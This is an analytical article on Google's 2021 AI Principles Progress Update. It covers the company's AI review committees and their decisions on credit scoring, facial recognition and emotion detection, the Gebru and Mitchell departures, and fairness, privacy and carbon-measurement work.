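# Google's 2021 AI Principles Progress Update

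## Google's AI Principles and its reports on them, 2018 to 2021

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes the company's efforts to apply its AI Principles, the charter for work on artificial intelligence (AI) that it adopted in June 2018. The report, a public PDF, is the third in a yearly series and has sixteen pages plus notes. After an overview and a one-page box with the principles, its four parts cover internal governance; research, tools and training; changes to products; and work with governments and standards bodies. Google wrote the report about itself, and most of the 53 notes link to its own websites, so readers usually have to look elsewhere to check a claim.

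The report was most likely published in December 2021, but neither the PDF nor any other source gives a date. The latest items in it that can be dated are from November 2021. They are a Google statement on racial equity and a new release of the Language Interpretability Tool, software for examining how language models behave. Google also wrote of expanding a staff workshop "next year", which suggests that it finished the text before the end of 2021. The latest possible date is mid-2022, because a Google post from that time, *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, gives the number of employees with AI Principles training as 32,000, up from 19,000 in the report. The reports before and after this one came out around the turn of the year. In mid-2021 Google called the previous one its "December 2020 End-of-Year report", and on 11 January 2023 Croak and Gennai (2023) wrote in *Responsible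 AI* that the company had "recently" published the fourth.

### Project Maven and the principles

Google worked under contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to surveillance footage from military drones. VentureBeat reported that the company supplied TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, and planned a system resembling Google Earth in which defence analysts could click on buildings, vehicles, people or crowds to see related information. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, and dozens resigned. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a WIRED article (Simonite, 2021), reports that over 1,000 researchers signed a letter of their own. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* says Google had reportedly agreed not to renew the contract by the time its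 chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the AI Principles on 7 June 2018.

9to5Google called the principles a response to the Maven backlash. Google did not mention Maven in the announcement. In its 2021 report, Google said work on an ethical charter began in 2017, again without mentioning Maven. These accounts could both be true, since the protest could have influenced the timing and the weapons clause of a charter already in draft. None of these sources shows what the draft contained before the protest began.

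Google set seven objectives against which it would assess its uses of AI:

1. Be socially beneficial, with likely benefits that substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, especially over characteristics such as race, gender, income or religious belief.
3. Be built and tested for safety.
4. Be accountable to people, with chances for feedback, explanation and appeal.
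5. Incorporate privacy design principles.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence, including open inquiry.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with the other principles.

Google said it would weigh four factors in applying the seventh principle: how closely a technology is related to a harmful use, whether it is unique or widely available, how large its effect will be, and whether Google is offering a general tool or building something for one customer.

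The company also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy, a list it kept until February 2025:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms;
- technologies meant for ends that conflict with widely accepted principles of human rights or international law.

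These exclusions are narrower than they first appear, and someone at Google would have to decide whether each project fell under them. The exclusion on overall harm lets Google go ahead with a materially risky technology if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The weapons exclusion depends on a technology's principal purpose, and does not clearly cover software for analysing drone footage, which was the subject of Maven. The remaining two depend on outside norms that the announcement does not identify. Google also said in the same post that it would continue to work with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

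### Who applied the principles

In December 2018 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, described how the company applied its AI Principles. A responsible innovation team handled daily operations and first assessments. Its members included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, provided technical and other specialist knowledge. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases, including those that affected several products. According to 9to5Google, reviewers considered the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes. They had completed more than 100 reviews by then.

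Walker wrote that most cases had aligned with the principles, but some did not go ahead as proposed. Google modified research on visual speech recognition, which works out speech from video of a speaker, and held back a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let customers build face recognition into their own software. The company did not name the leaders or members of the three groups, so outsiders could not tell who had made these decisions. Walker also planned an external advisory group to complement the internal process, but the diagram of governance bodies in the 2021 report includes no outside body.

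Google began publishing worked cases in 2019, in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*. One concerned a research paper on text-to-speech, which converts written text into a synthetic voice. Developers often have to retrain such a system from scratch for a slightly different task. The researchers had found a way to train a system once on a large amount of speech and then adapt it with much less data and time. This could help people who had lost their voices to illness or surgery, but it could also help someone imitate a particular person's voice to deceive others or get past a voice-activated security system.

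The reviewers asked whether publication might cause overall harm, and whether the method reproduced some ages, accents or genders more easily than others. They judged the potential for misuse to be limited because the method needed better training data than arbitrary recordings from the internet would provide, and because listeners could still tell the synthetic samples from the real speaker. Google gave no figures for either finding, and both describe the system as it was then. Google allowed the paper to be published but declined to release the models, or the code for creating them from arbitrary training data, because of the risk of overall harm. So the reviewers treated describing the method and releasing a working copy as different risks, and the decision not to release one did not assume that the system would keep its limitations.

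This case and several later text-to-speech reviews that went to senior executives led to a policy, which Google explained in mid-2020. Its products could use the technology only with user consent and with on-device privacy and security measures, and the company would not open-source the models.

Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes the procedure in more detail. Any employee could request an AI Principles review, in which internal reviewers assessed a research project, product or customer deal against the principles. The reviewers also searched upcoming work for risky projects and kept a library of past cases to use as precedents. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other organisations, had two review bodies of its own, one for custom deals and one for AI projects in development. The executive council could order major changes to any project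 referred to it, or stop the project.

Celebrity Recognition is the most detailed case in the 2020 report and follows from the 2018 decision on facial recognition. Customers in several industries had asked Google Cloud for face recognition. Google decided to offer it only in well-defined situations, starting with media companies that wanted to search and index large libraries of film and video. It ran fairness tests and commissioned a human rights impact assessment from the nonprofit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). BSR used the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to examine privacy, freedom of expression and possible discrimination. It warned that a customer could use the service for surveillance.

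Google says the product team adopted BSR's recommendations, and the limits are specific:

- Only customers that Google has vetted get access.
- The terms of service define "celebrity" and "professionally produced" content narrowly.
- Customers cannot add anyone to the list of celebrities, even for private use.
- Celebrities can opt out, and there is a procedure for complaints.

The ban on additions matters most for preventing surveillance, because without it a customer could upload a private person's face and search for them. Simonite's reporting gives Google's account some outside support. He reported that Microsoft and Amazon had for years sold face recognition for almost any use, including law enforcement, and that Google's restrictions ceded potential revenue to them. He also credited the Ethical AI team, which Google did not mention in its account of the case and whose two leaders were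 about to leave.

### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Margaret Mitchell started the Ethical AI team in 2017, inside the research division Google Brain, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. The team had about a dozen people. It produced model cards, which are short documents that describe how an AI model performs and where it falls short. Google presented them in its 2020 report as one of its main advances. The report's appendix lists four papers that Gebru co-wrote. Google published the report in December 2020, the month she left.

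The dispute was over a paper on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. Gebru wrote it with Mitchell and three other members of the Google team, along with a graduate student and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* takes its title from the idea that such a model repeats language, as a parrot does, without knowing what it implies. The paper gathers earlier findings on the energy that training consumes and on the difficulty of documenting bias in datasets too large for anyone to inspect. It has no new experiments. Its examples include OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's BERT, which by then helped run Google's search engine.

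By Gebru's account, which Simonite reported, Google executive Megan Kacholia told her in late November to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her a week to do it. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections that he had orders not to send her: the paper treated its topics "casually", was too bleak, and ignored how carefully Google had engineered its own systems. Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave after making sure her team could cope. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

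Kacholia refused the conditions the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the mailing-list message as conduct unfit for a Google manager. Google says Gebru resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her. Both are describing the same email exchange, in which Gebru offered to leave later if her conditions were not met and Google made her departure immediate.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", partly because one section left out newer work on making language models use less energy. He also said that Gebru and her co-authors had not followed the proper approval process. But Simonite reported that the paper had passed internal review before they submitted it to a conference. Many AI researchers pointed out that authors normally respond to complaints about missing citations by revising, and the conference's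 reviewers accepted the paper. The missing citations would explain a request for changes much better than an order to withdraw the paper.

Google employees had other explanations. Some thought the company was suppressing criticism of a technology with commercial potential. One who had experience of the review process said research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with rival teams. One Google researcher described Gebru's behaviour towards colleagues as "very far outside the norm". Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper, or why.

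After Gebru's exit, Mitchell wrote a script to search her own work email for notes on incidents of alleged discrimination. Google suspended her access in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, quoted the company's statement that she had removed "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two sides largely agree about the script but dispute whether it was the reason Google fired her.

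Google's 2021 report covered the episode in one sentence, which said that "a prominent researcher left Google in the past year" without naming her or mentioning the paper. The report does not mention Mitchell. It listed several changes that followed. Google had updated its research review process "to increase consistency and transparency", appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures, and more than doubled its staff retention team. It had also combined dozens of research and technical teams into one organisation, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, led by Marian Croak, an engineering executive whom Gebru had told about the paper before the dispute began.

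The claim about transparency is hard to reconcile with the reporting. A Google source told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from the company's lawyers and product teams. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, had already complained internally about lawyers' edits to another paper on large language models. In his view, the edits played down the problems the paper described and removed references to Google's own technology. The new process may well be more consistent than the one Gebru faced, but it also gives the people responsible for a product more say over research into its faults, which is in tension with the "open inquiry" of the sixth objective.

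## How Google reviewed AI projects in 2021, and what it decided

In 2021 a Google project could pass through three levels of review. Specialists in its own product team looked at it first. Central reviewers and several specialised committees formed the second level, and the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a group of senior executives, took the hardest cases. Google had started in 2018 with half a dozen full-time employees on this work, and by 2021 it counted hundreds of participants across dozens of teams. The work was probably a small part of the job for many of them, since Google said in July 2022 that a little over 200 employees had full-time roles in responsible AI.

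### The three levels

Product teams had their own specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety (preventing abuse). Projects in sensitive fields, or with risks that had no obvious remedy, could go on to a formal AI Principles review by the Responsible Innovation team.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, divides a review into four steps. Reviewers first identify the principles that apply to the project. They then analyse the scale of its possible benefits and harms, look for precedents, and consult colleagues who specialise in fields such as security or fairness. Next, they decide whether Google should pursue the project. Finally, they recommend tests and changes, sometimes after asking outside advisers. The last two steps must often have overlapped, because reviewers could approve a project with conditions.

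Several other bodies worked at the second level. The Privacy Advisory Council examined all projects, whether or not they used AI, for privacy problems. The Health Ethics Committee, which Google set up in 2020, had members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law, research and business, among other fields. In 2021 Google added an informal Health Ethics Cafe, where any employee could raise a bioethical question at any stage of a project. The committee took the most difficult of these questions.

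Google Cloud had two review bodies, which staff called "Iced Tea" and "Lemonaid". Iced Tea reviewed AI products that Cloud might sell to many customers, and Lemonaid reviewed custom systems that a single customer wanted. According to *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022), Andrew Moore, who led Google Cloud's AI work, thought the names were acronyms and that people had forgotten what the letters stood for.

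For each product, Iced Tea assessed benefits and harms under every AI Principle, discussed them in a live meeting and produced a plan of action. Tracy Frey, a Google Cloud director, wrote in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020) that the committee could confine a product to one use, attach terms of service, ask for a model card, or decide against the product. Lemonaid reviewed deals well before anyone signed them. Because Iced Tea had already covered the general products, Lemonaid could concentrate on unusual uses.

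Frey warned other companies against ethics checklists. She had tried to write one and concluded it was impossible, because the right decision depends on how the technology, the data and the use combine, and no two combinations are the same. Her committees relied on their own past decisions, which she called "case law". In 2021, however, Google piloted written review guidelines for surveillance, synthetic media and affective technologies, which detect or respond to people's emotions. The guidelines included "objective criteria" drawn from precedent and centred on dignity, autonomy and consent. Reviews on all three subjects had increased, and Google wanted to handle them faster and more consistently.

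The ATRC, at the third level, had a rotating membership of senior executives from product, research and business. Reuters reported in a September 2021 investigation, republished by Claims Journal (2021), that it had over a dozen top executives and engineers. In the 2021 report, Google did not name the members or explain who chose them, how long they served, or whether they voted.

### Whether review was compulsory

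In June 2021 Google encouraged staff at every level to request AI Principles reviews, but its 2021 report does not say whether anyone had to. Dave (2024), a WIRED reporter, wrote in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that these reviews were "not mandatory for most teams", while every project had to undergo a privacy review. He was writing more than two years later, but his account fits the 2021 report, which describes only the Privacy Advisory Council as reviewing all projects.

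The central team searched upcoming work for risky projects that, in Google's words from 2020, "should require a formal review". Frey described reviews as routine for Cloud's AI products and custom deals. Elsewhere, a team could apparently launch without an AI Principles review if it saw no ethical problem in its own work and the central team did not notice the project. Google did not publish an estimate of how often that happened.

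### Credit scoring

The 2021 report's most detailed case is about creditworthiness, meaning how likely someone is to repay a loan. Google had been concerned about unfairness in this area since 2017. In 2019 the Iced Tea committee considered whether Cloud should develop a creditworthiness product. It concluded that, with the technology and data of the time, such a product could have a disparate impact, producing worse results for some groups, such as women or people of a particular race, even if it applied the same rule to everyone. That would conflict with the second AI Principle, on unfair bias. The committee reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

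Customers were meanwhile asking for custom systems. Google wrote that during 2020 Lemonaid evaluated "multiple" proposals related to creditworthiness and decided not to pursue "many of these", without saying what happened to the others. These decisions led to a 2020 policy, still in force when Google wrote the report, that Google Cloud would not develop custom AI for assessing creditworthiness until it could appropriately mitigate the risks.

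Reuters reported the events behind the policy. In September 2020 a financial services company proposed using AI to judge whom to lend to. Google Cloud expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. After weeks of discussion, Lemonaid voted unanimously against the project in October. The system would have to learn from past data, and the committee thought it might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. Lemonaid had already refused three similar proposals over the previous year, including ones from a credit card company and a business lender. Frey, whom Reuters calls Tracy Pizzo Frey, and her counterpart in sales were eager for a general ruling, and the committee adopted one.

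The two accounts agree on the reason for the pause and the year it began, but they describe different committees. In the 2021 report, the deal committee consists of four senior executives from different parts of the company, who must all agree on every decision. In the Reuters article, it has about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Kahn's description, which came from Moore in January 2022, is closer to the Reuters one. So is Frey's from 2020, in which members of Cloud's review committees range from early-career staff to senior executives. None of these sources explains the difference, which matters because unanimous agreement among four executives is a very different check on a sale from review by a group of about 20 that includes junior staff and social scientists.

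Reuters also relied on Google employees for its account of the vote, and it did not name the customer. It quoted the policy that Lemonaid circulated to staff, in which the committee told the sales team that Cloud hoped to build credit applications someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. "Until that time," the committee wrote, "we are not in a position to deploy solutions." Neither the policy as quoted nor the 2021 report gives a test for when the research is advanced enough. The pause covers only what Google builds for a customer. Google did not say whether a lender could still use Cloud's general machine-learning tools to build its own scoring system.

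### Facial recognition, emotions and language models

Google explained in the 2021 report that Cloud's own product reviewers had proposed the 2018 decision not to sell general-purpose facial recognition, and that the ATRC had affirmed it. The executives advised Cloud to work on narrow uses, which led to the Celebrity Recognition service. Google said the restriction would last until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions", so this decision too was a postponement.

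Google had ruled out selling a facial recognition tool that customers could use on anyone, but it continued to use the technology in its own products. In its 2020 report, Google described a review of Face Match, which lets the Nest Hub Max, a smart home display, recognise household members and show each their own settings. The feature is off by default, and after setup the device matches faces itself without sending images to Google. The company also tested it for differences by gender and skin tone.

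Google left a related decision out of the 2021 report. Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that in 2020 the ATRC had held back new services that read emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. A system that labels a face "angry" may therefore be wrong in a way that better engineering cannot easily fix. Iced Tea then blocked 13 emotions that Cloud had planned to add to an existing tool, including embarrassment and contentment.

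That tool, released in 2015, already sorted photographs of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Iced Tea placed it under review in 2021, and Gennai and Frey said Google might replace it with a system that describes a frown or a smile without interpreting it. The ATRC's objection therefore stopped new emotion labels immediately, but the four existing ones were still available in September 2021. The 2021 report discusses affective technologies only in general terms, as an increasingly common subject of reviews and a source of new risks.

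Moore gave Kahn two more examples from Cloud. One customer wanted a system that would judge how stressed callers to a support centre were from their breathing and tone of voice. Google declined because of the danger of racial or ethnic bias. Google was also wary of software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. This case is harder because the intended use is good, but employers might use the software to obstruct union organising, and a repressive government might adapt it to track dissidents.

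The ATRC also made the 2021 report's only decision about large language models. It ruled that research involving them could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. This was stricter than usual because it made review compulsory for a whole class of technology. Google did not give the council's reasons, define a launch, or say what researchers had to do differently to be cautious. It also did not say whether the rule applied to models already in its products, such as BERT in search. Google later put one new model, LaMDA, through eleven separate reviews, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

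### Releases of research

Google described two other reviews in its June 2021 post. In one, reviewers decided not to release models that generate photorealistic faces of people who do not exist. Researchers had built the models using generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Google feared that someone would use the models to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) for disinformation.

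Reviewers had made a similar choice in 2020. A Google researcher and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had found five ways to fool a leading deepfake detector. Publishing the findings could help people evade detectors, but also help engineers strengthen them. Google allowed the researchers to publish the paper but withheld the model they had used.

The second review in the June 2021 post concerned a dataset, More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP). It covers 100,000 images of people from Open Images, a public collection of about nine million images. Annotators drew boxes around the people and labelled each person with a perceived gender presentation and age range. Researchers need such labels to test whether a vision system works worse for, say, older women. But the labels are guesses about sensitive characteristics based on appearance, and others could use them to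 train systems to make the same guesses. The reviewers allowed the release but required a data card, a short document explaining how the team made the dataset and what its limitations are. The 2021 report links to this data card as an example of Google's transparency work, without mentioning that reviewers had required it.

A data card warns users but does not restrict what they do. The reviewers evidently thought a warning was enough for labels on photographs that were already public, but not for a model that could produce unlimited fake faces.

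### How many projects Google reviewed

The 2021 report does not give the number of reviews or the rate of approval or refusal. Google had published at least a rough count of reviews in its December 2018 post and its 2019 and 2020 reports, and did so again in 2022.

| Source | Period | Number of reviews | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2018 post | First six months | More than 100 | "Most" aligned with the principles; Google held back a "small number" of product uses |
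| Google, 2019 report | Past year | "Hundreds" | No figures |
| Google, 2020 report | Since the 2019 report | "Hundreds" | No figures |
| Google, 2021 report | 2021 | None given | No figures |
| Google, July 2022 post | Since 2019 | "Thousands" | Three possible results, without figures |
| Google, 2022 report | 2022 | "Hundreds", by the central team | A "majority" approved if teams applied the reviewers' suggestions |

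These numbers are too vague to show a trend, and they are hard to reconcile. If each "hundreds" meant about 500, Google would have needed roughly a thousand reviews in 2021 to reach even two thousand by July 2022. Google may have done far more reviews that year, or it may have counted different things, such as by including the Cloud and Health committees in the larger figure. The next specific number is for 2023, when, according to Dave, the Responsible Innovation team conducted over 500 reviews.

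The refusals Google described show that its reviewers could stop a project and sometimes did, but without the total number of proposals, readers can't tell how strict the reviewers were. Lemonaid refused at least four credit proposals in about a year, which would be severe if it had received five and lenient if it had received fifty. The same is true of the council's rulings and the unreleased face models.

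Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that reviewers approved nearly everything, or that teams knew the precedents and dropped their worst ideas before requesting a review. The riskiest projects might also never have reached the reviewers, because review was optional for most teams. To judge the process, an outsider would need to know how many AI projects Google had under way, how many it reviewed, how many it refused or changed, and whether teams followed the reviewers' conditions.

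Frey defended limited disclosure, writing that publishing every decision would conflict with Google's privacy commitments and that people could trust the process if they understood how it worked. She also wrote that the work was hard to measure because alignment with the principles is often subjective. These are fair reasons to keep a customer's proposal confidential, but they do not explain the missing yearly totals of approvals, conditions and refusals, which would not identify anyone.

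### The objection to internal committees

Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make decisions alone when the consequences for society are so broad. They said an internal ethics committee cannot be truly independent, and competition limits how much a company will disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, an advocacy group, thought transparent and independent company committees might be the best solution, but he did not consider them realistic and favoured external oversight.

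The objection also applies to Microsoft and IBM, which had similar panels made up of their own staff. Microsoft's panel debated for more than two years whether to release software that imitates a person's voice from a short sample. It then allowed the release with restrictions, including a check that the speaker had consented. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's panel refused to adapt facial recognition for a client that wanted to spot fevers and face coverings.

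The companies replied that they would welcome clear regulation, which they compared to car safety rules and considered essential to public confidence. They also said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest, and asked for rules flexible enough to keep up with new technology. They answered the call for outside rules but not the point about independence. The credit case is better evidence for the companies, because Google's committee turned down paying customers in a market Google wanted to enter. But the public learned of the vote almost a year later, from a news agency, and Google can lift the pause without asking anyone outside the company.

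Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman who had held hearings on discrimination by algorithms, said that a company that gives up profit for the good of society has to answer to its shareholders, and its competitors may take the business it refused. He argued that legislation would put all vendors under the same rules.

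## The report's claims about research, tools, training and products

Besides its reviews, Google cited research papers, software tools, staff training and new products as evidence that it was applying the AI Principles. Google wrote in the 2021 report that it had published more than 3,300 research papers since 2018, more than 500 of them about "responsible innovation". The larger number covers "a variety of topics", so only the smaller one, about 15% of the total, is relevant to the principles.

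Google counted 79 such papers in its 2019 report, and in its 2020 report it counted more than 200 since then. If the definition stayed the same, the company published roughly another 220 in 2021. The definition may have changed, though, because Google's earlier counts covered papers on "AI ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy, and security", and the company never defined "responsible innovation" as a research category.

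The 2019 and 2020 reports also had appendices of publications, which the 2021 report replaced with links to a handful of papers. Even a partial list like the 2020 appendix lets readers see what Google was counting. That appendix included a philosophical paper on moral justification in machine learning, but also ReMixMatch, a general method for training models with few labelled examples that has no obvious connection to ethics. In early 2022 Google compiled a public collection of more than 200 papers on responsible AI, which partly made up for the missing appendix, though it would cover only about two fifths of the 500.

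### Fairness Indicators and MinDiff

Two of the tools in the 2021 report are for classifiers, models that sort things into categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. Fairness Indicators measures whether a classifier makes more mistakes with some groups than others, and MinDiff is meant to reduce the difference.

*Fairness Indicators* (Xu and Doshi, 2019) explained how the first tool works. A developer divides the test data into groups, and the tool calculates error rates for each, such as the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly marks as toxic (the false positive rate). The developer then picks one group as a baseline and compares the others with it. The tool adds confidence intervals, which help separate real differences from chance, and repeats the calculation at several thresholds (the score above which the classifier calls a comment toxic). Clicking a group's result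 opens the individual examples behind it.

In an example with invented numbers, a filter screens 1,000 harmless comments that mention a gender identity and 1,000 that do not. It wrongly removes 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. The overall false positive rate of 4% does not show that the rate is 6% for comments that mention a gender identity and 2% for the others.

Xu and Doshi warned that good results for every group do not prove that a system is fair. The tool can only compare groups that the developer has defined, and it needs data showing which examples belong to each group.

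MinDiff changes how the model learns, and *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020) describes why Google wanted this. A simpler remedy is to set a different threshold for each group, but that requires knowing every user's group while the product runs, which privacy policies often rule out. MinDiff needs group labels only during training, and only for a small part of the data. Google had also tried adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict the group from the first model's output, but the models too often broke down.

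The formula comes from Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*:

Loss = L_primary + λ × MMD(f(X₀), f(X₁) | Y = 0)

The goal of training is to minimize the loss. L_primary is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. f(X₀) and f(X₁) are the scores the model gives to members of two groups, and Y = 0 restricts the comparison to harmless examples. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the distributions of the two sets of scores differ, and is zero if the distributions are identical. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to that difference in the loss.

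The MMD is the average similarity of scores within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. In one version, the similarity of two scores x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/l²), with l set to 0.1. Identical scores have a similarity of 1, and scores 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.37.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives two harmless comments from one group scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and two from the other group 0.3 and 0.4. The average similarity is 0.684 within each group (counting each score's match with itself) and 0.101 between them, so the MMD is 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.101, or about 1.17. If the ordinary loss is 0.40 and λ is 0.5, the total is about 0.98. Training will favour a second model that has a slightly worse ordinary loss of 0.45 but gives both groups the same scores, because its MMD is 0 and its total is therefore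 only 0.45.

Prost and colleagues tested MinDiff on a model that used census records of about 40,000 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Without MinDiff, the model was 84.5% accurate and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. MinDiff could reduce the gap to less than one point while keeping accuracy above 83%. An older version of MinDiff, which penalised only the correlation between scores and group, could not get the gap below two points.

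The results from Google's own products are more mixed. One classifier's false positive rate, the share of harmless items it penalised, was 5.22 times as high for a protected group as for the majority with the older version, and still 2.82 times as high with MMD. In a recommendation system, the older version cut the difference in ranking accuracy between groups by 60%, and MMD removed 65% of what remained. Google's employees made all these measurements and did not name either product.

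Other researchers wrote their own version of MinDiff from the published description for *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which compares it with other techniques. This does not confirm the results inside Google's products. In its 2020 report, Google said that two dozen internal product pipelines, including some at YouTube, used Fairness Indicators. In 2021 it was less specific, writing only of "a growing number of product use cases" for the two tools.

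### Federated analytics

Checking for unfairness usually requires personal data, which is in tension with the principle on privacy. One of Google's answers is federated analytics, which lets engineers calculate statistics about data on people's phones without collecting the data.

*Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) gives the example of Now Playing, a feature on Google's Pixel phones that identifies music in the room. Engineers wanted to know which songs it recognised most often. Several hundred phones each calculate and encrypt their own figures, and Google's server can decrypt only the total. The first round of changes based on these totals increased song recognition by 5%.

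The encryption relies on random numbers that cancel out. For example, one phone might have recognised a song three times and another five times. The phones share a secret random number, 40. The first adds it to its count and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends −35. Neither message reveals a phone's count, but together they add up to the correct total, eight.

According to the 2021 report, the technique also allows "certain types of fairness testing" on models that learn from data on phones. Google gave no example of a test or its result. Users also have to trust that the company runs the calculation it describes. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced a newer version meant to make it clearer how Google handles the data.

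### Speech recognition with 3% of the data

Google wrote in the 2021 report that it had matched the best performance in speech recognition "with only 3% of the training data". *BigSSL* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind this statement, supports a narrower claim.

The researchers used 34,000 hours of transcribed English voice searches. A model trained on a random 1,000 hours, about 3% of the total, got 5.0% of words wrong, slightly more than the best earlier system's 4.8%. With all 34,000 hours, the error rate fell to 4.1%.

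The 3% figure also covers only speech with transcripts. The model had first trained on about a million hours of untranscribed YouTube audio, more than 25 times the size of the whole voice search collection. It had 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. So the method reduces the need for transcription, which is slow and expensive, but doesn't necessarily save computing or electricity. Google made the claim just after a sentence about "more compute- and energy-efficient models", so many readers would have taken it to mean a saving in energy.

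Speech recognition models that need fewer transcripts could still help people whose languages have few of them. Zhang and colleagues tried training with fewer transcripts in Hungarian, Hindi and Taiwanese Chinese. Training on English audio beforehand helped when a model had 100 or 1,000 hours of transcribed speech in the other language, but could make the model worse when it had the full collection.

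### The carbon cost of large models

The 2021 report cites *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a paper on the environmental impact of large models, but gives none of its findings. The subject was sensitive after the dispute over Gebru's paper. Jeff Dean, who had criticised how Gebru's paper dealt with energy use, co-wrote the cited paper with Patterson, Gonzalez and other researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley.

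They estimated the electricity and emissions from training five large models:

| Model | Developer | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | 86 | 47 |
| Meena | Google | 232 | 96 |
| GShard-600B | Google | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | Google | 179 | 59 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 1,287 | 552 |

The energy estimate is the training time multiplied by the number of processors, the average power of each, and a factor for cooling and other overheads in the data centre. GPT-3 trained for 14.8 days on 10,000 processors that drew 330 watts each, with an overhead factor of 1.10, which gives about 1,290 MWh. Multiplying by the average emissions of US electricity, 0.429 kg per kWh, gives about 550 tonnes, or about three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York.

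Patterson and colleagues also corrected an outside emissions estimate from 2019 for a Google project that searched automatically for better model designs. They lowered the figure from 284 tonnes to 3.2, a factor of 88. Part of the difference came from Google's efficient data centres. Most of the rest arose because the outside researchers had assumed that Google tested full-size models during the search, when it had used small stand-in tasks. Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should publish their own energy figures, because outsiders can't reliably reconstruct them.

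This is a good argument for disclosure, but it also means the public depends on the companies' numbers. Google measured its own models, while the GPT-3 estimate combines OpenAI's measurements with a national average for electricity. The totals also leave out hardware manufacturing, failed and preliminary training runs, and the energy used to answer users' requests. The paper cites an estimate by the chip maker NVIDIA that 80 to 90% of machine-learning work is running models rather than training them, so the last of these omissions may be the largest.

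In a follow-up paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued that four good practices could reduce the energy used for training by a factor of up to 100. The title presents the decline as certain, but the argument depends on the whole field adopting these practices.

### Whether scaling up is responsible practice

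Google also listed GSPMD, software that splits the training of a model across many processors, among its advances in responsible AI. A programmer writes the code as if for one machine and adds a few notes on how to divide the data, and the system works out the rest (Xu, Lee and colleagues, *GSPMD*, 2021). It kept up to 2,048 processor cores working at 50 to 62% of their capacity on models with up to a trillion parameters.

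There is a case for including GSPMD, because idle processors still use electricity and better coordination can reduce the energy needed to train a given model. GSPMD also grew out of GShard, the system behind the model with the lowest emissions in the table above. That model used about one fiftieth of GPT-3's electricity, largely because it activates only a small part of itself for each piece of text. However, it was built for translation, a different task from GPT-3's.

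The case against calling GSPMD a responsible practice is that its purpose is to make larger models practical. Xu and colleagues presented it as a response to the benefits of "model scaling", and Google used it for the 8-billion-parameter speech model and for LaMDA, its conversational language model. A company can use efficiency gains to build bigger models and end up using more energy. The ATRC's call for caution about large language models is also hard to reconcile with presenting a tool for building them as a responsible practice.

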